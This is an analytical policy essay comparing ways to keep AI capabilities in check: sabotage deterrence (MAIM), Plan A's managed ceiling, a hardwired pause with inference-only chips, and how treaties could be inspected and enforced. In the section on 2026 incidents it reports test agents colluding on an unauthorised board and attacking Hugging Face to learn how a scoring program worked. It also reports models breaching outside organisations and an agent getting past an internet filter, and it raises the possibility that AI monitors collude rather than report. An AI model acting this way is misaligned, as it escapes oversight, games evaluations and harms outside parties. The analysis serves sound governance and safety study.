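When *c* is zero, a rival does better by trying than by holding back, unless sabotage is certain to work. If the wasted money and effort make *c* equal to 0.1, sabotage has to work at least 83% of the time to deter. If the attackers also impose sanctions or strike other targets, raising *c* to 0.5, a 50% success rate is enough.

A government that doubts it can stop a project is therefore tempted to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war. Abecassis considers this a serious drawback because deterrence theorists generally regard denial, when credible, as more stable than punishment.

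Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would still be useful against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, which would slow it down. If it refused all inspection and kept protecting the project after repeated warnings, other governments would also learn how hostile its intentions were. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to gain time, but it doesn't show that sabotage can hold a rival below a dangerous level indefinitely.

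A sabotaged project would be harder to replace under a ban than under a ceiling, because there would be no legal AI industry to supply new chips and staff. However, a ban may drive cheats to small, hidden sites, which governments would have to find before they could sabotage them.

### Would a government carry out the threat?

The lower steps of the escalation ladder take little resolve. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence and military agencies already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. But bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be a direct attack on a nuclear power, so a rival may not believe the threat.

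If both sides believe the threat of sabotage, they may become too ready to act. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other obsessively and can easily misread what it sees. Arnold describes how this could lead to war. A government close to superintelligence would attack first because it expects to be attacked, and its rival, foreseeing this, would try to attack even sooner. Schelling feared the same pressure to strike first among countries rebuilding nuclear weapons.

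Hendrycks and Khoja reply that RAND has confused self-defence with aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one upsetting the balance. They expect more governments to accept sabotage as they come to understand what superintelligence could do. They also think the pressure for war would exist even without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it had no hope of disrupting a rival or stealing its models.

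The strength of that pressure would depend partly on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that it probably couldn't. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, using a plan it could never realistically test, while the rival used decoys, moved its weapons and kept its systems off networks. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power has much less reason to risk war over another country's data centre. In the same collection, however, RAND's Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government could start a preventive war over an AI advantage that didn't exist.

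Barnett and Scher consider a world where rivals restrain each other with threats of sabotage. They rate the risk of war as high, the risk of losing control of AI as medium, and the risk of misuse as low. They would prefer a halt, but their assessment of the risk of war is close to that of RAND's analysts, who do not share that goal.

A ban might make a threat more credible when the violation is large, because an attacker could point to a rule that everyone had accepted. It would make the threat less credible when the violation is small, because few governments would bomb another great power over 80 undeclared chips, even if those chips could exceed a low limit on training. Violations of a higher limit are more likely to be serious enough to justify a response, but they are harder to prove.

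### Sparing states that comply

A threat of sabotage gives a state less reason to comply if its rivals may attack anyway. In the example above, suppose a compliant government still has a 20% chance of being sabotaged, through error or malice, and would lose *c* if that happened. If *c* is 0.5, sabotage has to work 60% of the time to deter a breakout, up from 50% when compliant governments face no such risk.

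MAIM makes it hard to offer this assurance. Hendrycks and colleagues say superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", which suggests that a country could become a target just by being far ahead. Rivals could also use the threat of sabotage to hold back a commercial competitor. Since MAIM asks states to keep their projects vulnerable, a state that complied would have less protection if a rival broke its word.

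Iran's experience is not encouraging. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal even though Iran was complying with it, and the bombing in 2025 left outsiders with less knowledge of what remains of Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotaging an AI project could likewise leave rivals unable to see the work they were trying to deter.

Mueller suggests combining threats with rewards, such as sharing technology or being more open about one's own AI programme, so that states have something to lose by attacking or breaking out. A managed ceiling makes this easier because companies can keep earning money from permitted AI. Compliance is easier to demonstrate under a ban, since anyone can check that a sealed data centre has no power, but each country must give up more in return for a promise of safety.

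### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. His strategy, "Resilient Equilibrium", has four parts. The two countries would reassure each other through restraint and openness, and cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would improve its intelligence on AI. Each would also keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Finally, and most importantly for Mazarr, each would make its society and AI industry better able to withstand attacks and accidents.

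Under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage, so that rivals can stop them. Mazarr instead wants governments to hide, disperse and defend their AI infrastructure, so that nobody expects to gain by attacking it. He considers this closer to how nuclear deterrence kept the peace, because each superpower had weapons that would survive a first strike.

The disagreement is largely about how fast AI will improve. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Discoveries would still have to be tested and factories built, so no single moment would give one country complete control. Hendrycks and Khoja think fully automated research could let one country leap far ahead in months. On that view, dispersing and hardening data centres would be disastrous, because other countries would recognise the danger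 too late to stop it.

Mazarr's plan deals better with the kind of danger that has already appeared, such as the intrusion at Hugging Face, because stronger cyber-defences help no matter who is responsible. But it doesn't hold AI at any particular level. If some capability is too dangerous for anyone to have, resilience would do little to keep rivals from building it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND plan, has the same limit. It is meant to prevent conflict by making the AI industry more resilient without disrupting American progress.

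### Giving many states the power to stop a project

One proposal would extend MAIM beyond the two superpowers. An international organisation would gather most frontier chips into a few closely watched sites and supervise all advanced AI development there. It could punish violators by cutting off their access to the best models, and later to chips. A minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could also shut down a project remotely. As a last resort, a single country could bomb a site, and the sites would be in remote places to limit casualties.

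Spreading the power to stop a project solves a problem with Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which would let either the United States or China block an inspection of itself. It would also let other countries stop the organisation if somebody took control of it. Members would still get monitored access to advanced models, so the goal is a managed level rather than a ban.

Requiring several states to agree also guards against false alarms. Suppose each of ten members has a 5% chance per year of wrongly deciding that a project must stop. If any member could act alone, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown in a year would be 40%. If three had to agree, it would fall to about 1%. Both figures assume that members make their mistakes independently, but allies often share intelligence, so they could all make the same mistake. Allowing individual countries to bomb a site on their own brings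 back much of the danger that the voting rule removes.

The bigger difficulty is getting the leading powers to join. The United States and China would have to move their most valuable chips to places where other countries could switch them off. Under the proposal, France, Britain and the European Union could start a coalition and announce in advance when they would intervene against dangerous projects elsewhere. These warnings might help others take the danger seriously, but they could also look like blackmail, and the coalition would be threatening countries far more powerful than itself.

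### How long threats could work

Any version of this deterrence requires that rivals can see and reach each other's projects. Barnett and Scher think both conditions probably hold while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. Security also has to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival governments to spy on the project and sabotage it. A company that improved its security to protect its models could unintentionally keep those governments out too.

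Better methods would make projects smaller. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, a training run that would take 8,000 chips today would take about 37 in three years, too few for outsiders to notice. A government would also have trouble disabling many such clusters at once. Developers could split a large run between several data centres. Faster progress would leave less time to escalate gradually, and a government that expected this might skip the early warnings and start with a physical attack.

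Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary. They hope it will prevent a destabilising project for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable system. Arnold says that Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted inspections to help once development needs fewer chips or becomes less centralised. Those tools don't exist yet, and Arnold fears they may not arrive until after AI has passed the dangerous level. If deterrence only delays dangerous projects, its value depends on whether governments use the delay to build the inspections and agreements that would replace it.

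Threats also work only on those who can weigh them. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence to restrain governments, and on tight control of chips and model weights to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. An AI system that had escaped its developers would be even harder to deter, because it might have no territory or data centre of its own to lose and might not value its survival in a way that anyone could exploit.

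A government can still stop a project that might let a system escape, before that happens. The fear of sabotage may also make other governments supervise their companies more carefully. But once copies of a system are running on computers in many countries, bombing the original data centre achieves little. The system's own attacks could also look like sabotage by the country where it was built. At Hugging Face the intruders were models under test, and no government had ordered the attack. If something similar hit a Chinese data centre during a crisis, the Chinese government would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or the first step of an American escalation.

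## Does retained AI capability protect against cheaters or help them?

Spies, inspectors and saboteurs can all miss a well-hidden project. Schelling's doubts about abolishing nuclear weapons suggest keeping a few as insurance, so that a cheater never gains a monopoly. For AI, this would mean letting named holders keep powerful systems under supervision in case someone builds one in secret.

### Four nuclear assumptions applied to AI

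The nuclear argument assumes, first, that a small hidden stock is decisive against a country that has none. A hidden warhead can destroy a city whatever else its owner has, but a hidden AI model is only as useful as the chips that run it, because they determine how many copies can work at once. Its effect also depends on the capability class:

- **Cyberattack.** A secret model is most valuable when nobody else can find the same flaws. Defenders with a similar model can remove much of its advantage by fixing those flaws first.
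- **Biological weapons.** Having the same dangerous ability as an attacker protects nobody directly. It helps only if it speeds up vaccines, drugs or detection, and factories still need time to make them.
- **Superintelligence.** One such system might defeat any number of weaker ones. Retained AI would then be useful mainly for stopping the project before it finished.

Retained AI would therefore protect mostly by denial, whereas nuclear weapons protect by threatening punishment. A defensive AI system has to be in use and roughly as good as the attacker's to work, while a warhead can sit in a submarine for decades and still deter.

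The nuclear argument also assumes that rebuilding is fast. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. A country that kept its chips and methods but deleted its models would probably need months to train new ones. If it had kept the weights in a vault, it might have the model running again within days, but a thief who copied the weights could start just as quickly.

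A model is far easier to hide than plutonium because its weights fit on ordinary disks, but the chips needed to use it at scale are much harder to hide than the weights. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold, so a cheater would probably rely on chips it had set aside before the agreement.

The assumption that a retained stock doesn't endanger its owner is the hardest one to defend for AI. Unlike a stored warhead, which does nothing until somebody moves it, AI systems in use act constantly, and in 2026 some attacked outside organisations without being told to. AI can also help build its successor.

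### Plan A's moving ceiling

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from July 2026, describes year by year how AI capabilities could be held at a managed level. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes a deal in which the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres. Each side's auditors could see what the other side was doing in those centres. Developing the monitoring technology would take one or two years. Rodriguez and Cox, who also summarise the plan, report that the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add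 perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

From the early 2030s, existing companies would train stronger models in these data centres, under a ceiling that both countries raised at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the most brilliant humans, then spend years using these systems to work on *alignment* (making AI reliably do what people intend), medicine and the economy.

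Plan A does not assume such systems can be trusted. Their data centres would have so little outgoing bandwidth that copying a model over the network would take decades. Guards would search visitors for storage devices, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything the models did and report anything suspicious to people. Astral Codex Ten accepts that none of this would contain a true superintelligence, which is why the plan limits AI capability to below that level.

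### Would lawful projects stay ahead of hidden ones?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a country using the other 1.5% for a secret project would need more than a decade to reach self-improving AI and a decisive advantage.

Chip smuggling gives some reason to doubt the first figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That is roughly 3% of the world's frontier AI chips, and indictments and news reports account for less than half of the smuggled total. However, smugglers had to hide these chips only from American export officials. Inspectors inside China would have a better chance of finding them, unless the Chinese government helped hide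 them.

A hidden project could also be large in absolute terms. Plan A's median estimate for a covert Chinese project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for detection. At the chip performance assumed in the earlier inspection examples, a project of that size could perform 10^27 FLOP, Aguirre's entire ceiling, in about 19 days. Plan A therefore depends on lawful projects having vastly more computing power than hidden ones.

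Whether a decade is realistic depends on how strongly computing power affects the speed of research. If returns diminish as in Gan's model, where 16 times the computing makes research four times as fast, a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would work about an eighth as fast as one with the other 98.5%. It would need ten years to do the research that all the lawful chips together could do in about 15 months.

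That is plausible if the hidden project starts with models like today's. It is less plausible once the permitted systems are as capable as the most brilliant humans, because those systems might make the remaining research very fast. If that research could be finished in three months using all the lawful chips, a hidden project that had stolen one of the systems would need about two years.

The main difficulty with using retained AI as insurance is that a higher ceiling on permitted capability helps lawful projects stay ahead of a cheat but also leaves the cheat closer to the forbidden level. When the ceiling stops rising, the cheat can start to catch up, as in Gan's model.

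### Defence and safety research

The case for retaining AI capability resembles Kahn's point about small violations. A secret project with 100,000 chips would have 0.5% as many as lawful projects with 20 million, but it could be the largest AI project in the world if governments had dismantled the AI industry. Supporters of Plan A raise this objection to "Plan S", their name for a long halt like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

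The comparison is strongest for cyber-defence, where more chips let defenders search more software for flaws. Defenders still have to deliver each fix before an attacker uses the flaw, and the Firefox attacks succeeded because delivery took time. The comparison is much weaker for biological weapons, because having 200 times as many chips doesn't speed up a vaccine factory by the same factor.

Retained AI could also speed up safety research. Astral Codex Ten imagines Plan A's systems putting the equivalent of tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. That would be an enormous benefit if the work was genuine. But people would be relying on the systems to solve the problem of how to trust them, so early research would have to concentrate on detecting faked work.

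Companies could begin on a smaller scale now. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an auditor check the figures, and shift computing power away from making models more capable. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 64% to 19% of its computing power, while raising customer service use from 19% to 51% and other research, such as safety, from 4% to 11%. They roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% from January 2027 would delay a runaway in AI capabilities by a year, and say this would most likely not be enough.

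Some people favour retention mainly because they distrust rivals. On 30 November, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate something like Plan A or Plan S.

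An American lead protects only the United States and gives its rival a reason to race. Under Plan A's treaty ceiling, both countries would have equally good systems, so neither would gain a monopoly by seizing the data centres on its own territory. The other could respond with the same models, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal planners expected countries to do with nuclear plants.

### How retained AI could help a breakout

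The chips in Larsen and Dean's example could still do capability research. If the company returned to its old allocation, it would more than triple that work without buying any hardware. Plan A would leave even more latent capability, because the world would keep building data centres throughout the deal. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this extra computing power "dry tinder", since governments could quickly redirect it if the agreement collapsed.

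The plan treats better algorithms as a greater risk than more computing power, because a training method can leak to a covert project and a million chips cannot. It would therefore hold back methods while letting the number of chips grow. In the AI Futures Project's launch discussion, one contributor preferred the opposite, severely restricting the supply of chips while methods slowly improved, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years. Another doubted that controls on large data centres were enough, because researchers might publish a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware.

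A retained model can also do forbidden work without any further training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers models that can carry out restricted AI research themselves. Companies could fairly easily add such research to the uses their monitoring software already looks for, but proving to outside inspectors that the monitoring covered everything would be much harder. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, inspectors could be confident only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster.

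A small undeclared cluster is much more dangerous once a model that can do this research exists, because a cheater could run a stolen copy on it. Plan A's slow network connections would make it harder for outsiders to steal the model, but they would help less against theft by the government that employs the guards.

Retaining AI capability also gives people a reason to raise the limit. In Plan A, the US government pays every citizen a dividend that is tied to the amount of computing and rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The figures are speculative, but voters with that much at stake would be unlikely to welcome a cut in computing after a safety warning. Existing companies would also profit from a limit that kept newcomers out.

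People who want a higher ceiling could also argue for one, because Plan A's ceiling depends on judgments of risk. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that rules based on such judgments are less robust to a malicious or incompetent government, because the judgments are subjective. Both countries would have to agree, though, which would make it harder for one to raise the ceiling by itself.

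### What supervised agents did in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a supervised AI system getting out of control. It lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

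OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 joined the attack, whose main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

The three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July happened during tests it had set up wrongly, some as early as April. One of the models involved, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

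OpenAI responded faster in September. An agent in a training run got past a filter that restricted its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

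These incidents weaken the case for retention in two ways. The Hugging Face attack shows that even a leading developer running its own test may not know what its dangerous system is doing. The messages between agents suggest that AI systems used to watch other AI systems might cooperate with them instead of reporting them. Plan A would try to prevent this by using watchers from rival companies and countries, but nobody has tested that arrangement against systems as capable as those the plan would permit.

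However, these companies were competing to release products, not working under a treaty, and OpenAI's July test and Anthropic's tests deliberately exercised the models' attack skills. An agreement that removed the pressure to hurry might lead to much better isolation. Ramos argues in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* that companies should not be the only ones to assess the risks of products they profit from. Inspectors from a rival country would at least have no reason to overlook a failure.

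The incidents did limited damage, and OpenAI could still shut its agents down. A more capable system might be impossible to shut down once it had copied itself to other computers. *The Closing Window* rates the release of autonomous AI models as almost impossible to reverse.

### A hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a way to keep using AI while giving up the means to improve it. Their "hardwired pause" would last about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make *inference-only chips*, which can run a finished model efficiently but lack some operations needed for training.

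Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, told Nautilus that designers could also make the chips run only approved models. Some chips might even have one model's weights built into the hardware. Such chips already exist, but they sell poorly because new models soon make them obsolete. A pause would remove that drawback. But a dangerous flaw discovered later in a built-in model would be harder to correct, since the owner might have to replace the chip.

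In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say that existing training chips would stay in use at first and that governments would phase them out as inference-only chips became available. A few could go to internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would declare their work and carry it out openly.

The larger a preserve, the less time others would have to respond if a government seized it. With 10,000 chips and today's methods, the government would need about 290 days to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. With 100,000 chips, it would need about a month. Small preserves in several countries would be safer than a single large one, but scientists might be unable to study the largest models.

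Until the old chips are gone, inspectors would have to check that data centres were not secretly training models. *Article VII* of the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would allow limits on the speed of connections between chips and on the chips' own speed, memory bandwidth and numerical precision.

Measuring electricity use may also help. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested a meter outside the chips. When many chips train a model together, their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, and the researchers' program could usually detect this rhythm even when an operator disguised the training as ordinary use. The best disguise they found escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, but it needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model. This is promising for declared data centres, but it doesn't help with chips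 inspectors haven't found, and the result covers only training in which the chips work in step.

Fithian says inspectors have the advantage because a cheat would need more than 100,000 chips to train another Astra, and all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Epoch AI's figures are less reassuring. If the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China are a third of its total, it has about two million, and would have to hide at least 5% of them. The share is probably higher, because the chips that trained Astra are each more powerful than an H100. Hiding that many would be difficult but not obviously impossible for a government that had prepared in advance.

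The number would also fall as training methods improved. Suppose going well beyond today's frontier takes 100 times as much computation as Astra did, and the cheater has the same four to six months.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Chips needed today | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fall | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| 2 times | 10 million | About 310,000 | About 10,000 |
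| 3 times | 10 million | About 41,000 | About 170 |

Inspectors would still have a fair chance of finding the project after ten years at the twofold rate, but not at the threefold rate. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Progress might slow if nobody could run large experiments, so a ten-year pause is possible, but the researchers' confidence in it depends on a rate that nobody can predict.

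Holliday says AI could not improve itself by training successors on inference-only chips. That closes the most direct route from retained AI to more capable AI, but models on these chips could still help people find better training methods or generate practice attempts for a hidden cluster to train on. Restricting the chips to approved models would not prevent either use unless someone also monitored what those models did.

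The pause would keep the economic value of existing models, and companies could use them for defence. But a cheater might get better models while lawful projects would not, so the protection would weaken over time. The pause would also do little about accidents with existing models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, could still have run on inference-only chips.

### Weighing accidents against breakouts

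An invented example shows how the two goals could compare. Suppose that retaining a capability carries a 1% risk each year of a catastrophic accident and a 0.5% risk of a successful breakout. Eliminating it cuts the accident risk to 0.1% but raises the breakout risk to 2%, because nobody has a comparable system to use against a cheat. If *a* and *b* are the yearly risks and each year is independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 years is

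1 − [(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)]^20.

That comes to about 26% under retention and 35% under elimination. Retention looks better, but modest changes to the inputs reverse the ranking.

| Input changed, with the others held fixed | Starting value | Value at which the goals are equally risky |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly accident risk under retention | 1% | 1.6% |
| Yearly breakout risk under retention | 0.5% | 1.1% |
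| Yearly breakout risk under elimination | 2% | 1.4% |
| Yearly accident risk under elimination | 0.1% | None, since even zero leaves a total of 33% |

The risks may also change over time. If retained models kept improving and the breakout risk under retention therefore grew by 8% a year, from 0.5% to about 2.2% in the final year, retention would lose its advantage. Successful safety research would strengthen the case for retention by reducing the accident risk.

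Accidents and breakouts are weighted equally in the totals, but they may not be equally bad. A rival government that broke out might still want its citizens and perhaps everyone else to survive, but an uncontrolled AI system might not. If only the first catastrophe counts and a breakout is less than about 65% as harmful as an accident, elimination is better even with the original risks.

The 2026 incidents are not enough to estimate the risk of a catastrophic accident, because none was a catastrophe. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed five intrusions between them. If five a year were normal, a 1% yearly risk would mean that about one intrusion in 500 became catastrophic. If one in 310 did, the yearly risk would be 1.6% and retention would lose its advantage. Five intrusions are far too few to tell those two rates apart, and the rate could be quite different for more capable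 systems.

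## What happens after a violation is found?

The risk of a successful breakout depends partly on what governments do once they suspect one. They have to find out what the project is and get the violator to give it up, and this can take longer than the project needs to finish.

### Five thousand undeclared chips

Suppose a cooling technician tells American officials that a warehouse in China holds an undeclared cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents. (An American warehouse and a Chinese informant would raise the same problems.) The chips would have cost about $150 million at 2025 prices and would draw roughly five megawatts, little enough that satellites could miss the site.

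The cluster would probably break either kind of agreement. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose requires governments to register any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, and a managed ceiling would need a similar register. But the danger would differ greatly, because the cluster could reach the halt's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days and would need more than six years to reach a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. These estimates use Scher and colleagues' figures, which assume faster chips than the earlier inspection examples did.

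Under the halt, a few photographs of the warehouse might prove the violation. The draft treaty also rules out some obvious excuses, such as claiming that the chips are broken, because operators must treat broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Under a managed ceiling, the same warehouse might belong to a licensed company that was late with its paperwork or was storing chips for a new data centre.

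The United States would then raise its concern formally. Under the draft, China would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. That is fast for arms control (the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days), but the cluster could finish two forbidden training runs in five days. The United States could instead request a challenge inspection immediately, but China could use its veto on the Executive Council to block the halt.

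Enforcement of a managed ceiling would stall at the same point if it relied on the same kind of council. A few weeks' delay would matter less, though, for a cluster that was years from the limit. The exception is a cluster running a stolen copy of a strong permitted model, because that model would be dangerous without further training.

If China did let inspectors in, they could settle the matter under the halt by counting the chips. Under the ceiling, they would also have to work out how much the cluster had computed. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar measurement problem with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. In the 1980s American officials said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the cap, while many seismologists thought the officials were overestimating the size of the explosions. The treaty came into force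 only in 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better measurements.

### From sanctions to force

If the Executive Council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". But the Council acts by consensus, so it could take these steps against China only if China agreed.

The draft therefore lets any member act alone if it has credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, where China has another veto. After that, it could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the site. It must state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it cannot use the attack to take territory or change a government.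 Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions. A nuclear power seems very unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on its own soil, and the doubts about carrying out sabotage threats under MAIM also apply here.

This scheme doesn't clearly cover the 5,000 chips. Under the draft, if someone trains a model beyond the limits without permission, members are to assume that the aim is superintelligence. That assumption may not apply to a cluster whose owner has only failed to register it. The United States would need evidence of what the chips were doing, so it wanted the inspection.

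Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well the agreement's safeguards would work, and they name covert state projects and countries outside the agreement as two threats to it. A government might weigh the risk that a rival was secretly building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it first. In his 2025 talk, Scher worried that the United States and China might both hold back some chips before the count and assign a few top scientists to secret projects. A long notice period would give them more time to do so. If both had cheated, each might be reluctant to expose the other.

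### Clear lines and small overruns

Under a ban, governments can easily recognise a breach but will find it hard to choose a proportionate response. If the only serious penalties are sanctions and force, other governments may prefer to ignore a breach involving 5,000 chips, and a violator who expects this may add another 5,000.

Under a managed level, governments could impose a smaller penalty by cancelling some of the violator's licensed capacity in proportion to what it had hidden. Suppose hidden chips are worth as much to their owner as licensed ones, and inspectors find a third of hidden clusters. To make hiding unprofitable, governments would have to confiscate the hidden chips they found and cancel more than two licensed chips for each one. China would lose the 5,000 chips in the warehouse and over 10,000 licensed ones. If hidden chips were three times as valuable because they could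 do forbidden work, governments would have to cancel more than six licensed chips for each hidden one.

The halt that Scher and colleagues propose could use similar fines, because it lets countries keep registered chips for running existing models. Such fines would not be possible under a ban that had switched off every AI chip.

A managed level makes small overruns easy to excuse. If a government exceeds its allowance by 5%, its rival may decide that the difference is within the margin of error or isn't worth a crisis. If both then treat the higher level as the new allowance, ten such overruns raise it by 63%. Agreeing in advance on a penalty for each size of overrun would help, because nobody would have to decide each time whether to start a dispute. The parties could still argue about the measurement. Scher and colleagues try to prevent one such argument by specifying two ways to count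 a training run's operations and using whichever gives the higher total.

### Countries that stay outside

Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement covering only the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. Their draft agreement denies outsiders AI chips and the equipment to make them, but lets members use both under supervision. It also allows protective actions against countries that never joined.

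If the warehouse were in a small country outside the agreement, enforcement would be much easier. The United States and China would both want it closed, so neither would use its veto, and the country would struggle to replace any chips it lost. The legal basis would be weak, though. A treaty can't normally bind a country that hasn't signed it, and the draft relies on a broad reading of the right to self-defence to justify striking a project before it has harmed anyone. Smaller countries might also object that the two leading powers could enforce the rules against everyone except each other.

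Holding dangerous capabilities at a managed level could make joining an agreement more attractive, because members would have stronger models to share. Countries that stayed out would then have more to gain by stealing those models.

### Chips that enforce the rules

Governments would have less to decide if AI chips blocked forbidden work. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips sealed in tamper-resistant cases with a small security processor. The processor could prove what the chip had computed, or block computations that break agreed rules.

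An agreement could use these chips only for verification and leave governments to decide how to respond to a violation. Or the chips could enforce rules automatically, for example by blocking the training of a model above a certain size until it had passed safety tests. In the basic version, all the major governments would have to sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip would lock if it had not received a new or extended set.

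If the 5,000 chips in the warehouse had working security processors, an automatic ruleset would block the forbidden training run whatever happened in the Executive Council. The processors could also help if China claimed to have lost the chips in transit. Chips that needed regular licences would stop working once the supervising authority refused to renew those licences, so nobody would have to establish whether the claim was true.

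But existing chips don't have this protection, and inspectors would still have to find them. A chip also can't detect how someone will use its output, so automatic rules are better suited to limiting training than to preventing cyberattacks.

With verification alone, a government that decided to leave could switch all its legal data centres to forbidden work on the same day. Its rivals would see this and could do the same, which would limit the first government's lead but start a very fast race. An automatic ruleset prevents such a sudden defection, because the government would first have to make unrestricted chips. But if it secretly found a flaw that unlocked its existing chips, its rivals' chips would still be restricted, and it could refuse to sign any change that would unlock them.

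Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to compare these dangers. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each country, and losing a race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let *W* be the value of winning, *p* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the first country to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Complying is better than defecting if

*W*(1 − *p*)*q* < 1.

Suppose complying with a verification agreement is worth 1 to a government, winning is worth 1.5, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The government should then comply unless it thinks its chance of winning, *q*, is above 74%. If that chance would be 60% after openly leaving the agreement and 90% after using a flaw to secretly unlock its chips, leaving would be worth 0.81 and using the flaw would be worth about 1.2.

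Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable, unless a few hours of rule-breaking could bring a decisive advantage. Their result depends heavily on how much governments value winning. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, the threshold falls to 56%, and a government does better by defecting in both examples. The model also assumes that a violation ends the agreement as soon as the other side detects it, so it is little help in deciding how to respond to a minor violation like the warehouse.

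### Would a rival sign in order to cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would join an agreement intending to break it. They say American law would make American companies obey, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure the rules did not hold China back. They add that China is behind in chips and leading models, so it would gain if the agreement slowed the United States while China continued its own development.

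Dodge and Hochberg think inspection is almost hopeless, because a model can switch from legal work to a phishing attack within hours and leave nothing for an inspector to see. Proof of a violation might not help either, since other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and expertise, and to develop AI as quickly as possible.

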